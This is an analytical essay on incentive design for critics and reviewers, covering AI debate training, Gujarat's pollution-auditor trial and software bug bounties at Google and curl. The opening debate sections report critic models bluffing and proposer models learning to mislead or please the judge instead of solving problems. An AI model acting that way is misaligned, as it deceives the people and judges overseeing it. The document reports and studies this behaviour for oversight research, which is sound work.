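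The rebuttal made the judge better, but neither debater became more honest. The critic bluffed about as much as before, and the proposer answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. The critic had no incentive to stop bluffing because it was not penalized even when a bluff was exposed.

The proposer is just as free to mislead. It earns the same reward for denying a real flaw as for denying an invented one, and the researchers told it to argue as hard as it could against whatever the critic wrote. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal round made the selected answers more accurate on programming problems and visual puzzles. On mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean, it made them less accurate, and the proposer won more often. The Lean results are consistent with proposers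 talking the judge out of valid criticisms, but the group doesn't establish that this was the cause.

### Rewarding the critic with the answer key

The critic's reward in the DeepMind runs levelled off fairly early, and Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether the critic could do better. They held the proposer fixed and trained only the critic in two variants, this time using the correct answers.

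In the first variant, the critic gave its own verdict on each solution and earned a reward when the verdict was right. It learned to do this reasonably well, including on problems it had not trained on. So the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the bluffing in the debates wasn't simply the result of ignorance.

In the second variant, the critic was rewarded when the judge reached the right verdict after reading the critique, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. It improved only slowly. The researchers didn't investigate why, but they suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that critiques may change those votes too rarely. If the judge voted the same way on a solution whatever the critique, every critique of that solution would earn the same reward and training would stall.

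They conclude that persuading a judge of the truth is much harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots. Another of their experiments, which had no critic, suggests something similar. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, the proposer's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. A trick that fools the judge may work on any problem, whereas a real error is specific to the solution that contains it. If the same holds for critics, which nobody has tested here, smearing is easier to learn than finding real errors.

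The first variant is the closest thing in these experiments to a flaw bounty, except that the critic earns as much for passing a sound solution as for condemning a bad one. This removes the motives to smear sound solutions and to stay silent about bad ones. But a developer who has an answer key can train the proposer on it, as the 77.3% in the table shows. Such a critic would be useful if it stayed accurate on tasks without a key, but DeepMind didn't test this. The rewards in the two variants aren't directly comparable, because the critic had a different job in each.

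### Critics that are free to agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied critics that had no built-in reason to object. The study involved no training, and the critic could side with the proposer or against it. They compared this setup with "consultancy", in which the proposer defends its answer and nobody replies. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, and in each of five pairings a weaker model judged a stronger one.

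Their measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises right answers and how well it recognises wrong ones, so a judge can't score highly by always approving. They also reviewed the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answers themselves instead of summarising others' claims.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic, in points | Judge checked for itself, without critic | With critic |
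| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

The critic helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The first gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its statements as claims to check. Where it didn't help, it was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking once it had a critic. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the results can't show whether either would be enough alone.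 *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later rewrite by the same researchers, adds a maths task and describes the dividing line as a minimum level of judge ability.

These critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers, much like the art reviewers who weren't competing, whereas DeepMind's critic ended up objecting to nearly everything. They still helped most by getting the judge to reject wrong answers, without making it reject many more right ones. Rebuttals changed almost nothing; in the three successful pairings, the verdicts with and without them agreed in 94% to 99% of cases.

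If a critic can help without any reward for winning, a developer might do better not to train it to win. Arcadia Alignment's experiments give this some support. The group generated 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, then imitated training by favouring the solutions the judge liked best and the critiques that did the most damage. Adding a critic generally made the favoured solutions more accurate, but selecting the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain.

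DeepMind found the opposite in preliminary runs. Critics that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than having no critic, and sometimes did worse. The same was true of debates that allowed a draw. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten or twenty answers puts much less pressure on a critic than a long training run, which gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment suggests that training the critic might help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an untrained one.

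## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

DeepMind's critic objected to nearly everything because it earned nothing by approving. Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the opposite incentive. The factories they inspected were also their customers, so clean reports kept them in business. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised experiment in which the auditors stopped depending on the factories for their pay.

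### How factories bought clean reports

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each factory with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor made three visits of about a day each and measured the pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. The results went to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

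The court anticipated the conflict of interest and set rules to guard against it, but factories still chose and paid their auditors. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in the relevant sciences and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could keep the same client for no more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed their payments reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report to their funder, the researchers add that many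 of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

An auditor who reported a violation earned nothing extra and would probably lose the client, while an auditor known to be lenient attracted new ones. In the earlier inequality, this makes s, the pay for silence, large. The threat of being struck off was weak, because the board assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly reviewed them. Industry representatives then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board wasn't acting on them, but lost. The board and the researchers discussed how to repair the scheme and agreed to test some changes, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study.

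### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that had to hire a private audit firm. The researchers randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
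2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the audit found. This covered the average cost of doing the work, with a small margin.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
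4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the repeat readings.

In the first year, auditors knew about the repeat readings, but the researchers didn't announce any penalty for inaccuracy. For the second year, they scored each auditor by subtracting the repeat reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, then dividing by the standard deviation of the repeat readings to make the pollutants comparable. They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately and took the mean of the two. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

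Like DeepMind's critic when its reward depended on giving the right verdict, an auditor gained nothing by overstating pollution or by hiding it. The formula has a loophole, at least as published, because the differences keep their signs, so an auditor who understated one pollutant could offset that by overstating another. Since pay depended on rank, half the auditors would have earned the top rate even if all of them had been inaccurate.

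### Readings just below the limit

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. They hadn't warned the auditors that this might happen, and the results didn't affect anyone's pay.

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and 73% of their readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

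If factories had cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator had set a limit that suited them, the repeat readings would have bunched below the limit too. The auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. They also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found, which suggests that some wrote down a plausible figure without measuring, even when the plant was clean.

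| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as legal, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many particulate readings just below the limit.

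Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. So the improvement doesn't come from better firms joining the new system, or from firms being able to afford honest reporting once they had more money. The comparison is less conclusive when Duflo and colleagues use the gap between each auditor's reading and the repeat reading, which accounts for changes in actual pollution. The estimate for firms working under both systems is then about half the original difference, and a result that strong would arise by chance 12% of the time if the systems had the same effect.

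### Which parts made the difference

The experiment can't separate random assignment, central payment and repeat readings, because the researchers introduced them together. They had too few plants to test each part alone, and they argue that some parts would fail alone anyway:

- If factories still chose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even when the money came from a central pool, and repeat readings would do little to make leniency unprofitable.
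- If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory.
- If the researchers assigned auditors at random but the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, auditors would still have to invent readings.

Pay for accuracy is the exception, because it started a year later. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of 2010, when the new pay began. Plants under the old system showed no such jump. This is good evidence that the new pay mattered, though the researchers note that it wasn't randomised and something else might have changed at the same time. They attribute the decline through 2009 to factories cleaning up, but it might also mean auditors had noticed that they weren't penalised for inaccuracy.

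The evidence that repeat readings improved accuracy is weaker. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised the colleges might check readings there too.

The researchers' cost estimates suggest that pay alone can't explain the auditors' honesty. Taking real readings cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit in travel and laboratory work than inventing them. The best and worst pay rates in the second year differed by only 17,500 rupees, so a typical auditor could have made more by inventing readings and accepting the lowest rate. Most auditors probably feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate, and some may have preferred to do the job properly once they could afford to.

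### Emissions

About six months after the last audit, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollutant concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the researchers' own network, reports an overall reduction of 28%.

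Nearly all of the fall in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, because the regulator rarely responded to small violations with a closure warning or an order to cut off electricity. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

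A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also increase the estimated reduction. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11. They consider the extreme readings genuine because those plants had a record of violations.

In a parallel experiment, the regulator's inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. They cited more violations, but according to preliminary results in the report to the funder, pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and a penalty. Similarly, a confirmed flaw changes little unless the selector acts on it.

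About 30% of plants didn't file an audit in a typical year, and many of them went unpunished. Among the plants that did file, the drop in emissions was smaller and could have been due to chance, which suggests that the dirtiest plants under the old system were avoiding audits altogether. Proposers who can skip a review don't need a lenient critic, and psychology authors can skip ERROR's by never answering its request for consent.

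### What the regulators adopted

Gujarat's board reformed its scheme in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit. J-PAL writes that the board adopted the reforms the researchers had tested, but describes only these two. The researchers had also recommended that outside experts keep repeating some readings.

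In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. Auditors must be assigned to projects at random, may not have a financial interest in the project and can lose their registration for falsifying data. But another clause lets them accept audits assigned by the project's owner, and it is unclear how that fits with random assignment. The ministry left fees to later guidelines. A new agency will monitor auditors' performance, but the rules on assignment and conduct don't require repeat readings. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails.

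Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules don't address the conflict of interest that comes from who pays the auditors. The ministry introduced outside auditors partly because nearly half the posts at the state pollution boards were vacant. That shortage will also make it harder for the boards to check the auditors or punish the factories they report.

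Some members of the original team have since worked on a method that relies less on auditors. In Surat, devices in factory chimneys now send continuous readings of particulates to the regulator. J-PAL reports that factories in a trial market for pollution permits based on these readings emitted 20% to 30% less than factories under ordinary regulation.

### From factories to plans

The experiment is good evidence about auditors staying silent about flaws but much weaker evidence about false accusations, since auditors and factories weren't rivals. A factory couldn't dismiss the auditor the researchers had assigned to it, so the auditor could have demanded money by threatening a false bad report. The repeat readings made that threat riskier for the auditor. The colleges also worked for the researchers, not the factories, whereas some companies judge reports of flaws in their own products.

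Repeating a random sample of readings can expose an auditor who hid a problem. A payer who confirms only reported flaws would miss such omissions, because they never check the reports in which a critic found nothing. Random checks are also more likely to catch a dishonest critic who does more work. If a fifth of visits are checked, an auditor who invents readings on one visit has an 80% chance of escaping, but one who does so on 30 visits has about a one in 800 chance of escaping every time. Random checks therefore deter a critic hired to review a single plan much less.

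Pollution can also be measured again, whereas there may be no instrument to settle a disagreement between two reviewers about whether a plan will run late. A critic whose pay depends on agreeing with the second reviewer will learn to guess that reviewer's opinion. Even physical readings are an imperfect check, because auditors booked their visits in advance while the colleges that repeated the readings arrived unannounced. A factory could run its filters for the auditor and switch them off afterwards, which would make an honest auditor look inaccurate. The researchers also warn that over a longer period the colleges might start to collude with the auditors.

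Random reassignment takes little extra work when an audit lasts three days a year. A critic of a complicated plan may need months to understand it, and the researchers suggest longer assignments for such work, including financial auditing. But these give the two sides more time to become loyal to each other.

Checks on a sample also worked in Gujarat because violations were common. About 44% of the repeat readings at plants under the old system were over the limit, so an auditor who approved everything would soon be caught. If only one plan in a hundred had a serious flaw, a critic who approved every plan without reading it would agree with an accurate second reviewer 99% of the time. The payer could instead plant flaws to see whether the critic reports them. Duflo and colleagues cite Rahman's theoretical argument for such a contract, but consider repeat readings a good substitute because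 pollution varies enough by itself.

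## Software bug bounties at Google and curl

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who earned their fee whatever they found, people who hunt for security holes in software usually earn nothing unless they find one. A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a list of rewards, lets anyone examine its products, and pays for the flaws its engineers confirm. In 2023 Google paid 632 people in 68 countries this way. Few of these hunters have a competing product, so finding flaws is almost completely separate from promoting a rival.

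### From report to payment

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, describe how Google, where most of them work, handles a report:

1. The hunter describes the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the damage an attacker could do.
2. A security engineer works out whether the flaw is real and whether it threatens security, then reproduces it and assesses the harm. This sorting step, called triage, can take a couple of weeks.
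3. The engineer passes a real flaw to the team responsible for the product.
4. A panel sets the payment, usually within another two or three weeks. The maximum depends on how sensitive the affected product is and what the flaw would let an attacker do. The panel can add a bonus for a good report or deduct money if the flaw is hard to exploit.

If another hunter has already reported a flaw, a second report is a duplicate and usually earns nothing. Most reports don't lead to a fix.

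Engineers can often confirm a security hole by carrying out the attack themselves, whereas ERROR needs another researcher to confirm a mistake in a paper. Engineers still have to judge how serious the hole is, and the payment depends on that judgment.

Bug hunters send their reports to Google privately, so customers choosing between Google and a rival never hear about the unconfirmed ones. Even hunters who work for other companies therefore have little reason to smear Google.

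Hunters can still earn money by keeping a flaw from the company, because exploit brokers buy flaws too. Wang and colleagues note that brokers' offers tend to be orders of magnitude higher than a company's, though only for a narrow range of flaws. In the earlier inequality, a broker's offer is part of s, the pay for silence.

The payer has the clearest remaining conflict of interest. Google makes the product, judges the report and pays the bounty. It saves money if it calls a flaw minor or concludes that its own staff had already found it, and a hunter can't easily check either claim. Google explains its decisions and will look again if the hunter objects. Hunters also have some recourse outside the company. If a software project refuses to list a real vulnerability in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, the hunter can appeal, and someone else may list it.

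### What higher rewards bought

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for its most sensitive products, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least important products stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Their data covered 957 confirmed bugs from 487 hunters, with duplicates removed. The comparison group was two Google programmes whose posted rewards hadn't changed, one for abuse of its services and one for its open-source software. These programmes had 367 bugs from 199 hunters.

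| Bugs in the main programme | Per month before | Per month after | Average payment before | Average payment after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

Elasticity is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment. For all bugs it is 37 divided by 177, or about 0.21, so doubling the payment would bring in about a fifth more bugs. Google's reviewers label exceptionally good reports "high merit."

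There is only weak evidence that the higher rewards caused the increase of about 13 bugs a month. The number might have been rising anyway, so the researchers fitted separate trends before and after July 2024 and estimated the jump between them. The estimate was 10 extra bugs a month, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28. Google also launched a separate programme for its Cloud products in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. When the researchers removed all Cloud bugs, about 40% of the total, the increase disappeared. A large grant in December may have hidden some of the effect of the higher rewards by drawing top hunters away from their usual work.

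The evidence is better for the most valuable bugs. The study's figures imply that hunters found about 6 Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the change and about 20 in the six months after. A jump as large as the one at July 2024 would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). The estimated elasticity is 7.24, but with so few bugs the interval runs from 2.2 to 32. The comparison programmes showed no significant increase in any type of bug.

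The researchers also calculated the elasticities from the average amount Google paid, which goes up when hunters send in better bugs, even if the posted rewards stay the same. In the two comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the posted rewards hadn't changed. The elasticities of 7 and 1.3 therefore aren't a reliable guide to the effect of another reward increase.

Part of the gain seems to have come from hunters changing targets. The share of bugs found in ordinary Google products (Tier 2) fell by about half. Established hunters found a larger share of the Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before. About as many newcomers joined each month as before, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers.

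Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of bug hunter. Professionals look for flaws where the rewards are highest. Most participants come across a flaw while using a product for something else, and report it if the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up. A higher reward doesn't lead these participants to find more flaws.

The number of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the easier ones. This fits the earlier arithmetic about searching for rare flaws.

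The study counts only confirmed bugs, so it can't show whether the higher rewards also attracted more false reports. The researchers ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly because AI bug-hunting tools became popular the following year.

### False reports at curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data, with tens of billions of installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, works on it full time, and the project isn't owned by a company. It received security reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations.

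Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes how much work a report creates for the curl project. One of the security team's seven experienced maintainers usually replied within an hour, and several then investigated the claim, which took hours or days. The project had received almost 600 reports in just over six years, and by September 2025 three or four were arriving each week. Most reports didn't describe a real security problem.

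People had begun using AI models to write reports that looked convincing but were wrong. curl didn't charge for wrong reports, so almost any guess was worth sending. According to ITPro's *Google pauses open source bug bounty scheme over AI slop submissions* (2026), curl once received seven submissions within sixteen hours.

The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The project also stopped helping bug hunters claim rewards for curl flaws from anyone else.

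The invented reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg wrote in his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) that curl had tried taking reports on the code-hosting site GitHub and returned to HackerOne in March. About 15% to 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, slightly above the rate in 2024, before the AI-written reports. Many more described an ordinary bug.

The end of the bounty may not explain the rise in good reports to curl, because AI models also improved over those months and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same rise. Google said in October that the vast majority of automated submissions to its open-source programme, which still offered rewards, were invalid. This suggests that money does attract false reports, although Google and curl receive different kinds of report and may not reject them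 by the same standard.

After curl stopped paying, the number of reports didn't fall, and by April it had doubled. Hunters evidently had other reasons to report flaws to curl, presumably including the credit for finding one in such widely used software. This fits Google's low elasticity for bugs in general. The increase doesn't show that bounties are unnecessary, because *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) notes that Stenberg himself had said that lower rewards drive away some highly skilled professionals.

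### Too many real flaws

curl's problem since March 2026 has been accurate reports in numbers that its maintainers can't keep up with:

| When | Reports reaching curl | How curl handled them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | 3 or 4 a week | Paid a bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities |
| April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | Took reports through HackerOne after ending the bounty |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | The same |
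| July 2026 | None, apart from one private email | Closed to vulnerability reports for the month |
| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day for roughly a week | Moved less serious reports to a public list |

Even if a report takes only six hours of the team's time, ten reports a day take 60 hours.

AI tools now find most of the flaws, but people still have to confirm them. In May 2026 curl received the results of a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had initially given only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security holes. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that the security team spent several hours on them and confirmed one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains and one was an ordinary bug.

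By October, Stenberg objected when people told him to ignore the "slop", because the reports were mostly correct. He complained that they ran to hundreds of lines and that AI models were bad at judging severity, as human hunters had been before them. Many reports describe combinations of settings that no real application is likely to use. Stenberg (2026) argues in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that listing such flaws protects no one and makes work for everybody who has to respond. The code does misbehave, but reports of these flaws are false reports as defined earlier, because the flaws don't matter. curl still can't dismiss all its low-severity reports, because someone else could use the CVE appeals process to list the genuine vulnerabilities among them.

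The July closure was meant to rest the team. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), on the same blog, Stenberg calls it possibly the project's best decision in a long time. No emergency forced the team to reopen. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no worried company signed a support contract. It was too early to know whether attackers had exploited anything in the meantime.

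From 26 October the project asked hunters to file low- and medium-severity reports publicly on GitHub and keep only serious ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg hopes outsiders will help check the claims and fixes, and he accepts that attackers will learn of minor flaws slightly earlier. Anyone can also now read an accusation before the team has confirmed it. This could matter for a product competing for a contract, but it matters little for curl, which isn't.

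Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*, reported more than 50 submissions under the new policy. curl had also joined an Anthropic programme that scans important open-source projects, after Anthropic reported a high-severity vulnerability in curl. The scan produced 45 findings. By then the team considered five of them vulnerabilities and almost all the others ordinary bugs. The team had 18 CVEs waiting for the next release.

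### Two programmes that stopped accepting reports

The Internet Bug Bounty pools donations from software companies to reward people who find flaws in open-source software. It had paid out more than $1.5 million by March 2026, when HackerOne, which runs it, stopped accepting new submissions. HackerOne said AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The programme had spent 80% of its money on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them.

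HackerOne (2026) added in its policy that it was looking for ways to align incentives so that discoveries lead to lasting fixes, and it has not announced a reopening. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the JavaScript platform lost the money for its own bounty as a result. Paying for confirmed flaws had been based on the assumption that finding them was the scarce part of the work.

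Finding more flaws may not help if the repairs are poor. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in September's. It also describes a test by the password company 1Password in which about half of the AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw.

Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products on 1 October 2026 for the opposite reason. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers. The programme is one of the two that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Google still accepts reports of supply-chain problems, such as a way to tamper with the software it distributes, and directs bug hunters to its other programmes or to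 one that rewards patches. The pause will last until at least the first quarter of 2027, when Google has promised an update.

Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* quotes Google as saying that it would reduce some rewards for Android and Chrome but expected to pay out more in total during 2026. Lower rewards make sense if AI has made bugs easier to find, but they may also drive away some of the professionals whom higher rewards attracted in 2024.

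### Reputation and proof

In a 2016 paper, Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags analysed why bug bounty programmes receive invalid reports, well before AI models could write them. A hunter decides how carefully to check a report before sending it, but the organisation bears most of the burden if it is wrong, so the hunter checks too little. Programmes have tried to shift some of that burden back to hunters.

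One way to limit poor reports is to make hunters' access depend on their record. Node.js, overwhelmed by poor reports over the winter, began to require a score of at least 1.0 on HackerOne's Signal, which reflects the quality of a hunter's past reports. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), from 19 February 2026 newcomers without a score could no longer submit through HackerOne and had to contact the project's security staff on Slack instead.

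A score deters false reports only if the hunter has a good one to lose. A newcomer has none, and someone with a bad score can often open another account, so Node.js had to exclude newcomers altogether. Yet at Google, a small group of productive newcomers accounted for part of the increase in valuable bugs. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, instead limits new hunters to one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a payment.

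Another remedy is to demand a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the attack. Writing one used to take skill and time, which discouraged guesses, and it let engineers check the claim quickly. AI models have mostly removed the first advantage. Stenberg says that producing a demonstration now takes "just a prompt or two". Demonstrations still make claims quick to check, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge relied on them to confirm flaws automatically. But a demonstration proves only that something goes wrong, not that any user would ever run into it.

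Before Google closed its open-source programme to product reports, it tried requiring better evidence for certain classes of flaw. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reports that the rule began in March and that acceptable evidence included a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or a fix that the project had already accepted. Six months later, Google was still receiving more invalid reports than it could handle. The rule may have covered too few classes of flaw, or Google may have had to read each report to judge the evidence.

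Requiring proof can also lead reviewers to reject reports of real flaws. Oyama and colleagues describe a case in which the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. The reviewers wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys, but getting it would have meant using them in an actual attack. The reviewers closed the reports without paying.

### A worked example of a deposit

The bounty platform Cantina requires bug hunters to pay a deposit with every submission. It keeps the deposit if the report is spam or careless AI output, and returns it if the hunter made an honest mistake.

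Suppose that a confirmed flaw earns $1,000 and that an AI-written report costs its sender $1. Reviewing a report costs the payer $150, and fixing an average flaw saves the payer $5,000. Nobody pays the hunter for silence. Under the earlier rule, a hunter reports when

t > (c + d)/(b + d),

where t is the chance of confirmation, c is the $1, b the $1,000 and d the deposit. For the moment, the platform keeps the deposit whenever a report fails.

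Without a deposit, a report is worth sending for the reporter if it has more than a 0.1% chance of success. On average, someone who sends 100 guesses, each with a 2% chance of success, makes $1,900. The payer spends $15,000 on reviews and $2,000 on bounties, and learns of two flaws worth $10,000 in total.

| Deposit | Confidence needed to send an AI-written report | Average profit on a 2% guess | Average profit on a careful report |
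| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | 0.1% | $19 | $400 |
| $20 | 2.1% | −$0.60 | $392 |
| $30 | 3.0% | −$10.40 | $388 |
| $150 | 13.1% | −$128 | $340 |

The careful report in the last column takes $200 worth of the hunter's time and has a 60% chance of confirmation. A small deposit stops hunters from submitting guesses but hardly affects the careful hunter.

The payer shouldn't simply charge the full $150 that a review costs. A review is worthwhile when t × 5,000 is more than 150, so the payer wants to see any report with more than a 3% chance of being right. A $150 deposit would discourage hunters who are 10% sure, although their reports are worth $500 each on average. If k is the cost of a review and H the harm that a fix prevents, the hunter's threshold matches the payer's when d is approximately

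k × b/H.

In the example, that is 150 × 1,000/5,000, or $30. The approximation works when writing a report costs almost nothing and the deposit is small compared with the bounty. It also requires the payer to have time for every worthwhile review. When ten reports a day reach a few maintainers, each review displaces other work, so k is higher and the deposit should be too.

Refunding deposits for honest mistakes is fairer but deters guessing less. If a well-written guess gets its deposit back half the time, a $30 deposit costs the guesser only $15 per failure on average, and the 2% guess becomes profitable again, earning $4.30. The platform also has to judge whether the hunter was careless as well as whether the flaw is real. Since the platform keeps forfeited deposits, it has some reason to be harsh.

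Duplicates reduce the careful hunter's profit much more than the deposit does. If another hunter has already reported half of the real flaws, the careful hunter's chance of payment drops from 60% to 30%. With a $30 deposit, the average profit falls from $388 to $88, even if the platform returns deposits on duplicates. Hunters who use the same AI models probably find many of the same flaws, and Stenberg has noticed more duplicates at curl that match in detail. Some audit contests split the payment among everyone who found the flaw.

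A deposit could also deter people who find a flaw by accident. Wang and colleagues think such people make up most of Google's participants, and some of them won't open an account and stake $30 to do a company a favour.

### When the rules cost more than they save

Rules such as proof requirements and deposits burden hunters but not attackers, who don't submit reports. Oyama and colleagues built this into a model in which expert hunters and criminals race to find each severe flaw in a company's product. Whoever finds it first either reports or exploits it. In the model, the rules drive some hunters away, so the company has fewer reports to review, but criminals win the race more often.

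In one calculation, stricter rules cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. Based on the published figures, the remaining hunters each put in about 17% more effort because they faced less competition, but total effort still fell by 60%.

Whether the stricter rules helped the company depended on how much reviewing each unit of searching caused. With no review burden, they raised the company's total cost from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. At a burden of 0.2, the extra damage and the saved work almost cancelled out. Total cost rises linearly with the burden, so the rules start to benefit the company at about 0.21. This break-even point rises with the cost of a successful attack, so the rules do the most harm to companies that would lose the most from one.

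These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged when the rules tighten. A company that adjusted the bounty each time never gained from stricter rules at the values tested, because it could reduce the number of hunters more cheaply by paying less.

The model assumes that all reports come from experts who are really searching, so it leaves out the flood of AI-written guesses that the rules are meant to stop. A $30 deposit might drive away thousands of guessers and very few experts, in which case the rules would look much better than they do in the model. Oyama and colleagues don't have data on who leaves when a platform tightens its rules.

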